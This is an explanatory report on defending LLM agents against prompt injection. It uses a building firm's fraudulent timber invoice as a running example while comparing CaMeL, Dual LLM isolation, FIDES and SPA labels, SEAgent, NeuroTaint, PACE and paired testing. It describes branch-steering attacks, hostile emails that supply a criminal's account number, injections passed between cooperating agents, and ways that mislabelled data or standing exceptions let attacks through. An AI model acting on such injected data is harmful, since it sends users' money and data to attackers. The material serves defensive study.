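*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow, which is what actions can run and under what conditions, from data flow, which is the values that those actions and conditions use. A planner that never sees untrusted text secures the control flow, but the data flow remains vulnerable unless someone writes suitable policies and keeps them up to date.

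### The timber merchant's invoice again

Suppose the building firm's clerk asks the assistant to pay the timber merchant's latest invoice. The planner might write this program:

| Step | Value | Source that CaMeL records |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest invoice email | The email's text | Supplier email |
| Have the quarantined model extract the amount | £8,400 | Supplier email |
| Have the quarantined model extract the account number | The criminal's account | Supplier email |
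| Pay that amount into that account | A proposed payment | Supplier email, for both values |

The program contains one payment and no change of bank details, so the email can't add another payment or alter the supplier file. But the email still supplies the account number, and with the plain Dual LLM pattern the money would go to the criminal. With CaMeL, the firm could require every account number to come from its verified list. The interpreter would then block the payment or show the clerk that the number came from an email, which the earlier approval screens didn't show.

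A different program could avoid the problem by taking the account number from the verified list and only the amount from the email. However, the clerk's request doesn't require the planner to write it that way.

The clerk's original request, to pay whatever was due, is riskier. The program would have to check all the supplier mail and make a payment for each invoice the quarantined model identified as unpaid. A false invoice could then trigger an extra payment, because the emails determine how many times the payment step runs.

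Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that use false data to direct a program down one of its own planned paths. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks on agents that operate websites. The paper's Dual LLM agent used GPT-5 to plan and a much smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to read the screen. The agent stopped all 51 prompt injections from OS-Harm, an existing benchmark.

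In the researchers' own tests, the attacker supplied misleading data, and an attack counted as successful if the harmful action reached a web request or tool call. Attacks succeeded in 89.5% of cases against the Dual LLM agent and 94.4% against an ordinary agent. When the attack changed only a value, not the action or destination, it succeeded against both agents in 96% of cases. No attack succeeded once the plan also fixed in advance which values and destinations each path could use.

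### What a limited output can still carry

Designers can narrow the data channel by restricting the form of the quarantined model's output. Costa and colleagues rank types of output by how much information they can carry. A choice among *n* possibilities carries at most log₂ *n* bits:

| Output | Possibilities | Maximum information | What a hostile email can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an invoice is due | 2 | 1 bit | Cause or prevent a payment |
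| One of four permitted tasks | 4 | 2 bits | Choose the task |
| A British sort code and account number | 10¹⁴ | About 46.5 bits | Redirect the money to any account |
| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Pass on a new instruction |

An account number holds about as much information as six characters of ordinary text, which is too little for a useful instruction. But the fraud requires only the number, and the restriction is a format check, so it can't verify whose account it is.

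Costa and colleagues suggest that an operator could let a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted text influence a consequential action, because the text contributes only one bit of information. Whether this is safe depends on what the answer is used for. A wrong answer about a meeting request puts a false entry in a calendar, but one about whether timber has arrived could release an £8,400 payment. Their experiments didn't include these restricted outputs.

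Separate contexts can also limit the effect of any one document. Willison describes an agent that looks for this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. Each file is read by its own sub-agent, which answers only whether the file is relevant. A hostile file can cause its sub-agent to answer yes, but it can't change the answer for any other file. The accounts department then receives the hostile file, so someone there still has to check it.

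### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks are impossible for a planner that never sees the data. Costa and colleagues define this limit by considering every state *d* that the data might be in when the task begins. If *S*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that would complete the task in that state, the task is data independent when at least one sequence works in every state:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible states *d*

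Otherwise, the task is data dependent.

The request "Forward this file to the accountant" is data independent because the planner can store the file in a variable and send it, whatever it contains. The task stays data independent if the user also asks for a summary, because the quarantined model can write the summary without changing the planner's actions.

"Do whatever today's list says" is data dependent. If the list might say either to pay the merchant or to order nails, no single sequence is right in both cases:

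{pay the merchant} ∩ {order nails} = ∅

A planner can't know which action to take without reading the list, however capable the model is. If it reads the list, it can complete the task, but whoever wrote the list then chooses the actions.

A planner can still handle some data-dependent tasks by preparing for each possibility. It might write a program that adds a meeting to the calendar if the quarantined model finds a request for one, or let that model choose from a short list of tasks. This may explain why estimates for AgentDojo differ. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that about 20 of its 97 tasks are data-dependent, while *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds only six that require the agent to change its plan as it works.

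A menu doesn't help if today's list contains something nobody anticipated. It may be better to decide whether the planner can read the list by checking who can edit it. If only the clerk can, the list deserves the same trust as the clerk's request, and the planner can read it. If suppliers can add items, letting the planner read it would let the suppliers control the firm's actions.

The 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark all require the agent to adapt its plan. They also include useful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks, because an isolated planner can't respond to instructions it doesn't receive.

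Operating a computer through its screen creates similar difficulties, because the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and windows that may or may not be open. Foerster and colleagues found that the programs averaged 4.9 tool calls for AgentDojo tasks but 41.1 for computer-use tasks, and about half of each computer-use plan was fallback steps that never ran. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do as an ordinary agent, the separated version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five.

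### CaMeL's results and what followed

The 2025 CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeL reduced successful attacks to nearly zero while the agent remained useful, but an initial plan was usually enough for AgentDojo's tasks. Later tests have largely confirmed the security result, with mixed results on how much work an agent can still do.

*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks achieved the attacker's goal. The agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw is a competing system, and adapting CaMeL to the test may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

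Switching on CaMeL's policy checks also halves the share of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). An operator who wants the protection of these checks has to accept the lower completion rate.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks that a main agent divided among specialists. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planners also needed a full description of each tool's output in advance, because they had to write code to process results they would never see.

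Most of the remaining failures came from committing to a program too early. In some runs, a specialist had no data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued anyway. Similarly, a program that requested October's invoice could receive September's and pay it again.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for several agents. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how much protection CaMeL adds to the newest models. However, the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and a determined attacker would adapt theirs.

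Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data, including an implicit flow of the kind Denning described. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true. When the condition is false, anyone who sees that the variable is unchanged can infer this, but CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret because the program never ran the line that would have changed it.

Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents. Computer-checked proofs show that its interpreter prevents such leaks, except for what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

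### Separating applications and agents

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates applications from one another by running each in its own process, called a spoke, with its own model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, selects the applications needed, and passes messages between them. These messages must follow a declared format, and the user must approve each exchange unless they have already given permission. For about three-quarters of the requests tested, IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than a system without isolation.

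IsolateGPT protects applications from one another but doesn't address injection within a single application. If the building firm's mail and bank connections were separate applications, an email couldn't make the mail application's model use the bank directly. But if one accounting application handled both, the same model would still read the email and propose the payment.

Even with separate applications, the clerk's request to pay an emailed invoice requires an account number to pass from the mail application to the bank. The hub warns users about exchanges that weren't in its plan, but this exchange would be in the plan, so the clerk would again have to notice the false number.

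Separation can also fail when protected agents work together. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a main agent requested details of job applicants from a database agent, summarised them, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL. The main agent's planner never received the database's contents, but the interpreter inserted the summary into the request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message, including hostile text from the database, as a trusted instruction and planned an extra email to an outsider.

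The researchers' solution is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner handles the data only as variables. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and none with this change. At the building firm, the mail agent's summary should likewise reach the payment agent as data, even though it comes from another of the firm's agents.

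### Two models or two contexts

The planner is protected by its separate context. Two instances of the same model can have separate contexts, since shared weights alone don't carry text from one to the other. Using different models doesn't protect the planner if they share a conversation history. Garby and colleagues likewise treat isolation as a matter of starting, copying and clearing conversations.

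The experiments fit this account, though none compares the two arrangements directly. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model for planning and reading, and their stricter design stopped every attack in the benchmark, so a different model wasn't needed to stop hostile text from adding actions. Zingrillo and colleagues' Dual LLM agent used two different models, but that wasn't enough to stop false data from misdirecting its actions, and branch steering still succeeded in 89.5% of cases.

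Reading is usually easier than planning, so a smaller model may be enough for the reading role. Willison notes that this model could run on the user's own computer, which would keep private documents away from the planner's provider. In computer-use tests by Zingrillo and colleagues, GPT-5 with the small screen-reading model completed 36.8% of tasks at an average cost of $0.33, while Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles completed 38.8% at $0.63. However, a weaker reader could be easier to mislead into returning false values.

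Using models with different weights could also help when one checks the other's reading, because their mistakes may overlap less. Foerster and colleagues tried this with independent models and found that some attacks still succeeded and that broader checks blocked more legitimate work. Such a check would not help the building firm, because two independent models could both read the fraudulent email correctly and agree on the criminal's account number.

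## Labels that follow the data

An account number looks the same whether it comes from a confirmed list or a criminal's email. Information-flow control lets software distinguish the two. The software labels every piece of data the agent takes in, combines the labels when data is combined, and checks them before each action. The model can't edit the labels, so an email can't change them even if it misleads the model.

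### How labels combine

Costa and colleagues use labels with two parts. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. They write the combining rule as ⊔. For integrity, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted:

T ⊔ T = T; T ⊔ U = U; U ⊔ U = U

Only people who may read every input may read the result, so the full rule for integrity *i* and readers *R* is

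(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

An operator can also replace T and U with a list of everyone who could have written the data. Data drawn from two sources gets the union of their lists, so a text based on the clerk's order and the merchant's email is labeled {clerk, merchant}.

The context's label combines the labels of all its messages. The model's output gets the context's label, since any message may have shaped the output. A tool's result gets the label of the call, combined with the labels of any data the tool read. An agent therefore can't make a value more trusted by copying it, summarising it or saving it in a file.

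Suppose the model proposes to call a tool *f* with *n* arguments. Let ℓ*f* be the label of the decision to call it, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of the arguments. The policy permits a consequential call only if

ℓ*f* ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, any readers)

An agent may call a consequential tool only if the decision to call it and every argument are trusted. The operator chooses which tools count as consequential. A separate policy limits who may receive data, as in Microsoft's example of Marco and the sales figures. This policy can't prevent a prompt injection by itself, but it limits the damage because even a misled agent can't send data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

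### The invoice, call by call

Suppose the building firm applies these rules on the Monday of the fraud. It treats changing bank details and making payments as consequential, but not reading or saving notes. It trusts the clerk's request and also the firm's orders, which only the clerk can edit.

| Proposed call | Label of the call | What the software does | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
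| Look up the timber order | T | Runs it; the order is trusted | T ⊔ T = T |
| Open the merchant's email | T | Runs it; the email is untrusted | T ⊔ U = U |
| Save a note about the new account | U | Runs it, and labels the note U | U |
| Change the merchant's bank details | U | Stops it | U |
| Pay £8,400 | U | Stops it | U |

The software doesn't have to recognise the email as a fraud or find an instruction in it. The saved note also keeps its label, provided the supplier files store labels along with text. If Friday's run then reads that note, the run's context becomes untrusted too.

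On an ordinary Monday, however, the labels are the same, and the software stops the honest payment. It would also stop a payment to the electricity company, which has nothing to do with timber. That payment would go through if the assistant made it before opening the mail, so whether the work gets done can depend on the order of the steps.

### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues published in 2025, applies these rules and adds hidden variables like those of the Dual LLM pattern. It hides part of a tool's result only if that part would make the context's label more restrictive. For a list of emails, for example, the planner might receive the dates but only variable names in place of the subjects and texts. Unlike in CaMeL, the planner can reveal a variable's contents, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

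The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers confidential data that flows directly into a call, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose the assistant reads the firm's private accounts and visits a merchant's price page only if the firm can afford more timber. The request contains no private text, but the merchant could still learn something about the firm's finances from the visit. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the size of network messages.

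Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property over noninterference, which would rule out such inferences but would in practice forbid almost any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something private.

The guarantee also holds only if the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy and the labels are right. By default, FIDES treats an answer to the user as inconsequential, so a false email can still produce a false summary that misleads the clerk. Labels don't prevent accidental errors either, such as entering £84,000 instead of £8,400.

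### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. If one attack was in the body of an email, for example, they marked every email body as untrusted. The labels were therefore certain to cover every place an attack would appear, which an operator can't guarantee in advance.

The researchers paired each of 97 ordinary tasks with every one of the 36 attack goals that shared its setting. The attack text used knowledge of the available tools. In the main tests, GPT-4o did both the planning and the quarantined reading. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded once the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark scored wrongly or that the policies permitted.

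The basic agent also stopped every attack once it had labels and policy checks. The hidden variables mattered mainly for how much work the agent could still do. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
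| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel was the exception because the policies allowed many of its tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data only made the work harder. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may lose less performance when data is hidden.

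Better models can't remove all of the loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy is meant to block the resulting payments.

The perfect security result also covers less than the policy for consequential actions would suggest. According to Costa and colleagues, the policies in these tests didn't check the arguments passed to tools. They stopped untrusted text from choosing an action, but a trusted payment could still take its account number from a hidden email. To stop the building firm's fraud, an operator would have to apply the stricter policy, at least to the account number.

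### Microsoft's experimental versions

By 2026, Microsoft had moved these ideas from a benchmark into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The support, developed with GitHub, is experimental, and users have to switch it on. The agent then keeps one label for its whole context, updates it after every tool result, and checks it against policies before certain tool calls. These policies cover only selected tools on GitHub's own MCP server.

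The version in Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, also puts untrusted results into variables, which the agent can query through a quarantined model. If a call breaks a policy, the software blocks it or asks a person, depending on how the developer configured it. Developers can also list tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context.

Microsoft's sample policy for posting a message to a Teams channel shows how labels can reduce the number of approvals:

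1. If the agent's context is trusted, the software allows the message.
2. If the context is untrusted but everyone in the channel may already read the content, the software also allows it.
3. Otherwise, it asks the user and names the people who would gain access.

The first rule assumes that the user meant to share the content if their agent has read nothing untrusted. The second rule protects secrets but doesn't ensure that the message is true. An injected instruction could still make the agent post a false payment notice to colleagues, as long as the notice contained nothing they weren't allowed to read.

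Producing the labels takes a lot of work. Most MCP servers don't supply any, so Microsoft released a gateway that adds them. For each tool, someone must describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft plans to propose a common format for labels and policies to the MCP community.

### SEAgent's graph of the task

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, checks the path that information has taken. The software draws a graph of each task, with a node for every user, agent, tool call and database, and an arrow wherever information passes between them. Before a tool runs, it compares the graph with written policies. The main policy against prompt injection denies a call when the graph contains the path

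*A* → … → *B*

where *A* is a tool that returns unfiltered outside content and *B* is a tool of moderate or high sensitivity that writes or executes something. The path can pass through several agents. In the smart home where an untrusted search agent asks another agent to unlock the door, a similar policy finds the path from the search agent to the lock and denies the call.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. No attack succeeded against SEAgent on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can make agents misuse tools or steal data. Ji and colleagues had added attacks hidden in databases to InjecAgent, and these succeeded up to 80% of the time without protection.

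SEAgent also seemed to interfere little with legitimate work, wrongly stopping only two tasks in API-Bank, a test of everyday tool use. But the researchers measured security on AgentDojo and false alarms on API-Bank, so the results don't show how many of AgentDojo's read-then-pay tasks the policies would stop. The same policy would have blocked the building firm's honest payment. The tests with several agents used no labels or policies, so their good completion rates don't show how enforcement would affect task completion.

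In SEAgent, each tool has a fixed label, whatever it returns. The firm's mail tool would be labeled unfiltered even when it opened a message from the clerk. On Friday, when the assistant reads the false number from the supplier files, the graph begins with a local file tool. The main policy covers only outside sources, and SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, so it would probably allow the payment.

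### Labels that last beyond one request

Girrens and Wang designed SPA, published in August 2026, for agents that reuse results from earlier requests. For each result, SPA stores the value, its label, and a description of what it contains. A later planner receives only the description. If its plan uses the result, the software fetches the value during execution and restores the original label. Monday's false account number would therefore still be labeled untrusted on Friday.

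SPA's labels can have more than two levels. For secrecy *c* and integrity *i*, the rule is

(*c*₁, *i*₁) ⊔ (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (*c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂, *i*₁ ⊓ *i*₂)

Here ⊓ takes the lower level of trust, because SPA puts trusted data at the top of its scale. The result is at least as secret as its most secret input and no more trusted than its least trusted one. Each tool has a minimum level of trust for its inputs, so the firm could match these levels to its action tiers and require a higher level for a payment than for a note.

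SPA checks the planner's complete plan before any tool runs. If a step runs only under some condition, SPA adds the condition's label to the step. Suppose the plan pays the merchant only if an email reports that the timber has arrived. SPA then labels the payment untrusted, even if the account and amount come from the firm's own records. SPA would stop a payment based on a false delivery report, which a list of verified accounts can't do.

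Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version in which they had split its tasks into several requests:

| Test | Label checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all of these attacks. On the original benchmark, the label checks stopped only the remaining four of 949 attacks, all in banking. On the longer version, the 0.2% is two runs, which the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plans.

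That does not seem worth the drop in completed tasks, but the attacks mostly tried to add new actions, which a fixed plan prevents anyway. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they only weakly test delayed attacks through memory. Label checks are most useful when a stored false value ends up in a payment the user wants, and these tests provide little evidence about that case.

With label checks, later requests could still use earlier work. When an earlier step had stored something relevant, the later plan retrieved it 89.9% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the checks.

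### When one untrusted sentence marks everything

The main objection to labels is that they spread too far. As with the Biba model's low-water mark, one sentence from a stranger can cause nearly every useful action for the rest of the task to be blocked or sent to a person. In Girrens and Wang's test on AgentDojo, label checks stopped about 53% of runs before execution.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison exaggerates this drawback. Researchers tend to compare a labelled agent that may never ask for help with an unprotected agent that may do anything. In practice, operators make unprotected agents ask before consequential actions. The paper therefore counts the human decisions each design needs. On AgentDojo, an agent with simple labels reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5, compared with an agent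 that asked about every consequential call, and completed at least as many tasks.

This answers part of the objection, but a firm that pays emailed invoices all day would still get a request for almost every one.

**Finer labels and hidden variables.** The software can label each argument separately if the planner hasn't read the email. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay the timber merchant's latest invoice, and the planner keeps the email in a variable. The firm could set these requirements:

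| Part of the payment | Where it comes from | Label | Firm's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | The clerk's request | T | Trusted |
| Account number | The verified list | T | Trusted |
| Amount | The email | U | Must equal the amount on the firm's order |
| Payment reference | The email | U | None |

The legitimate payment goes through without another approval. If the plan took the account number from the email, the number would be untrusted and the software would stop the payment. But the decision is trusted only because the clerk named the merchant. If the clerk had asked to pay "whatever is due", the first row would be untrusted.

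*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends this idea by letting untrusted text supply a value only after trusted code has checked that value and released it for one particular field. For example, a file path found in an error log may determine which file an agent edits, but not which tool it uses or whether the edit is approved. Text that software might later interpret, such as a command or a patch to a program, needs approval for its exact effect.

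In 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro saw no unauthorised action run, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the agent's output, and 61 because the software didn't authorise the effect. In the other 35, authorised actions ran but didn't complete the task. The design still relies on good checks, since a check that tested only the format would release the criminal's account number.

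A person can also **endorse** a piece of data, which means raising its label after looking at it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that contains a to-do list with ten items. An agent that reads the email would need approval for ten individual calls. If the user endorses the email first, one decision is enough, and the context stays trusted.

The agent Prudentia is built on FIDES. It has access to the labels and policies, and must explain why it needs to reveal a variable before doing so. It can then request endorsement, or accept an untrusted context if it has no consequential calls left to make. Compared with FIDES, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human help and reduced human decisions by a factor of up to 1.9.

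These counts include only tasks that the agent completed and assume that a person would have approved every request, so they measure how often the agent asks but not how well people answer. An endorsement also permits more actions than a single approval does. If the user overlooked a harmful eleventh item on the to-do list, the agent could carry it out without asking again. The clerk who accepted the merchant's email as genuine would probably have endorsed it too. Kolluri and colleagues rejected a similar blanket permission for releasing private data because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation.

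### Estimating what really influenced an action

Another reply is to measure influence more precisely. If the newsletter the assistant opened didn't affect the electricity payment, there seems little reason to stop it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which estimates influence from an agent's log after a task. It first checks whether the arguments of a consequential call contain text from a source, whether copied, partly copied or reworded. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text and has a model predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. This resembles the noninterference test for a single source, but that test actually runs the agent a second time. NeuroTaint also keeps its records between sessions, so it can trace a report back to a document that the agent saved days earlier.

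Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information from an untrusted source influenced a consequential call. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| Method | Influenced calls missed, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 13 | 16 |
| FIDES, as Cai and colleagues tested it | 92 | 106 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against FIDES than it seems. In many of the false alarms, an untrusted source came before a call but didn't affect it. A cautious label is supposed to flag these calls, because the software can't rule out an effect. The misses are harder to explain. In one example, a poisoned search result makes the agent choose a different tool, and Cai and colleagues say FIDES misses this. But in Costa and colleagues' design, any call the model proposes after reading an untrusted result is untrusted.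 The tested version looked for known paths between tools, so it was apparently weaker than that design.

More importantly, a trusted label records that the software never gave the model any untrusted text, whereas an estimate is a judgement that the untrusted text the model read did not influence it. That judgement can be wrong, and NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the influenced calls. If the firm used it to clear payments, an attacker could keep sending emails until NeuroTaint missed the influence of one.

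The confidence scores don't fill the gap, because the model reports its own confidence and nobody has calibrated it, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean the answer is wrong one time in a hundred. NeuroTaint also tests sources one at a time. If two emails contain the same false claim about a delivery, removing either one might leave the payment unchanged, so both could appear to have had no influence. Since NeuroTaint runs after the task, it can help a firm investigate a payment but can't stop it.

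PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a defence that acts before each call. It combines a graph of where data came from with a check that the user's request authorises the call's effects. It finds protected data in a call by searching for known values and a fixed set of re-encodings, so it can miss data that a model has paraphrased, translated or split up. In tests, PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons, and reduced ordinary performance by at most three percentage points. But the tested version could restore calls that the graph check had blocked, so the paper's full guarantee applies only to a stricter version that the tests didn't cover.

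An estimate can also save work without replacing the label. Costa and colleagues describe earlier research in which software estimates which messages matter for a response, and the model then writes the response again from those messages alone. If the estimate is wrong, the new response may be worse, but the model still wrote it without reading the other messages. The assistant could prepare the electricity payment this way, using only the clerk's request and the firm's own records. Untrusted text might still influence the payment by affecting which messages the software selects.

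### Wrong labels and wrong policies

Even exact tracking fails if the first label is wrong. The building firm might mark its supplier files as trusted because they belong to the firm. The assistant's note about the new account would then become trusted as soon as another task read it. GitHub's MCP server similarly labels every file in a private repository as trusted, although an employee may have pasted a stranger's text into one.

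Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so software could treat that address as trusted. This wouldn't detect a hijacked mailbox like the timber merchant's. They also mention raising a document's label after a prompt-injection detector has approved it, but warn against relying too much on such detectors.

Operators are under pressure to choose labels that cause fewer interruptions. Both of SEAgent's false alarms on API-Bank involved a tool that reads Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest marking that tool as trusted in real use. This would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the main policy would no longer stop an action caused by a sentence planted there.

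A policy can fail even when every label is correct. If the firm forgets to list a new payment tool as consequential, the software will let an untrusted context use it. If the firm treats drafts as harmless but another program sends them, an untrusted message can go out. Santos-Grueiro's design treats text as inert only if nothing downstream will act on it, so someone has to establish that for each tool.

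Exceptions can weaken a policy over time. When a SEAgent policy asks the user for a decision, the user can choose to always allow the same pattern, and the software then gives that exception priority. A clerk tired of approving honest invoices might permanently allow the path from supplier mail to payments, which the fraudulent invoice also takes.

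## Testing for escalation

One mistaken label or forgotten exception can still let supplier mail influence payments, and the building firm might not notice until money goes missing. The firm can look for such gaps by changing what the assistant reads in its low tier and checking whether its high-tier actions change.

### The same task with a different email

A paired test runs the same task twice, changes only the untrusted input, and compares the consequential calls and their arguments. It is a practical version of Rushby's comparison of two runs. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) uses this design to study unreliable tools, keeping an agent's instructions, tools and budget fixed and changing only what the tools return.

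The building firm could run such a test in five steps:

1. Copy the mailbox, supplier files and assistant's memory to a test system with a simulated bank.
2. Write two versions of the timber merchant's email that differ in one respect.
3. Give the assistant the clerk's usual request with each version, starting from the same copy each time.
4. Record every high-tier call it proposes, with its arguments and the checks it passed.
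5. Compare the two records.

What the firm changes in the email determines what it can find out:

| Difference between the emails | What to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| One adds a sentence about a new bank account | Whether the assistant proposes new bank details | The email can prompt an action |
| Each gives a different account number | The account on the payment | The email can supply an argument |
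| One says the timber has arrived, the other that it is late | Whether the assistant proposes the payment | The email can supply a reason |

The comparison also reveals missing payments, which a gate can't detect. To test for delayed influence, the firm can alter Monday's email, carry the files and memory forward, and compare Friday's payments.

Two runs can diverge after a small early difference, which makes it hard to tell which text caused a later tool call. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that makes a similar comparison while an agent works. Before each tool call, the defence replays the agent's original history with the outside text rewritten to weaken any commands, and checks whether the model still proposes roughly the same call. A replay isolates one decision but leaves out any influence the text had through earlier decisions, so a tester would use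 complete runs to measure the total effect and replays to locate its source.

### Separating influence from chance

Because a model's output varies, *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends comparing distributions of behaviour over many runs. The simplest way to measure ordinary variation is to test the original email against itself. Suppose the firm gets these results:

| Email | Runs | Runs in which the assistant proposes new bank details |
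|---|---|---|
| Original, first batch | 20 | 1 |
| Original, second batch | 20 | 3 |
| With the sentence about a new account | 20 | 9 |

The two batches with the original email differ by two runs. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time. The assistant proposes the change in 9 of 20 runs with the added sentence and in 4 of 40 without it. If the sentence had no effect, a result at least this unlikely would occur about 0.6% of the time, so the firm can reasonably conclude that the sentence influenced the assistant.

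Arguments can need fewer runs. If the payment always goes to whichever eight-digit account number the email contains, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. An effect that occurs in one run in ten has about a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. Li and colleagues, who designed PACE, note that noninterference compares whole distributions of behaviour, so a finite number of runs can't establish it. The model may also change between batches, so *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of tests that compare related inputs, recommends recording the model version, settings and state of the tools.

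### Influence the user wanted

A paired test detects influence, but some influence is legitimate. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 sets of matched cases to separate the two. In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice:

| Version | Source of the account number | Recipient | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Alice | Yes |
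| 2 | A banking tool | Alice | Yes |
| 3 | A banking tool | Mallory | No |

The researchers calculated a score that some defences use to estimate whether the user's request or outside text contributed more to an action. Moving the number from the request to the tool made the payment look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than replacing Alice with Mallory did.

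A tester therefore has to determine whether each difference passed an authorised check. If the firm changes the amount in the merchant's email and the comparison with the order stops the payment, the assistant was influenced but the gate worked. There is a cross-tier leak if the firm changes the account number and the payment goes to the new account.

Changes that are irrelevant to an agent's task should never affect its decisions, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) includes a requirement about this. If changing a sentence in a newsletter changes a payment to the timber merchant, the firm has found a fault without having to work out who authorised what.

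### Following a marker

Paired tests show that text had an effect but not how it travelled. To trace its path, a tester can plant a marker, a harmless and distinctive value that software can search for later. Markers can also stand in for secrets, as in the UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents that places fake secrets in a container with no outgoing network connection. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses a marker so that simple software can score the result without a second model as a judge.

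An exact code is easy to find, but it is easily lost because, as Cai and colleagues point out, agents routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read. Adding a second marker, such as an odd but harmless fact, helps because it can survive rewording. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) similarly tests both unusual strings and patterns of meaning in web pages.

Suppose the firm's test email contains the delivery code KT-4417 and mentions that the merchant's yard has a green crane. The tester might find this:

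| Where the tester looks | Delivery code | Green crane |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's summary | Present | Present |
| The assistant's memory | Missing | "Collect from the yard with the crane" |
| The payment agent's context on Friday | Missing | Present, copied from memory |
| The proposed payment | Missing | Missing |

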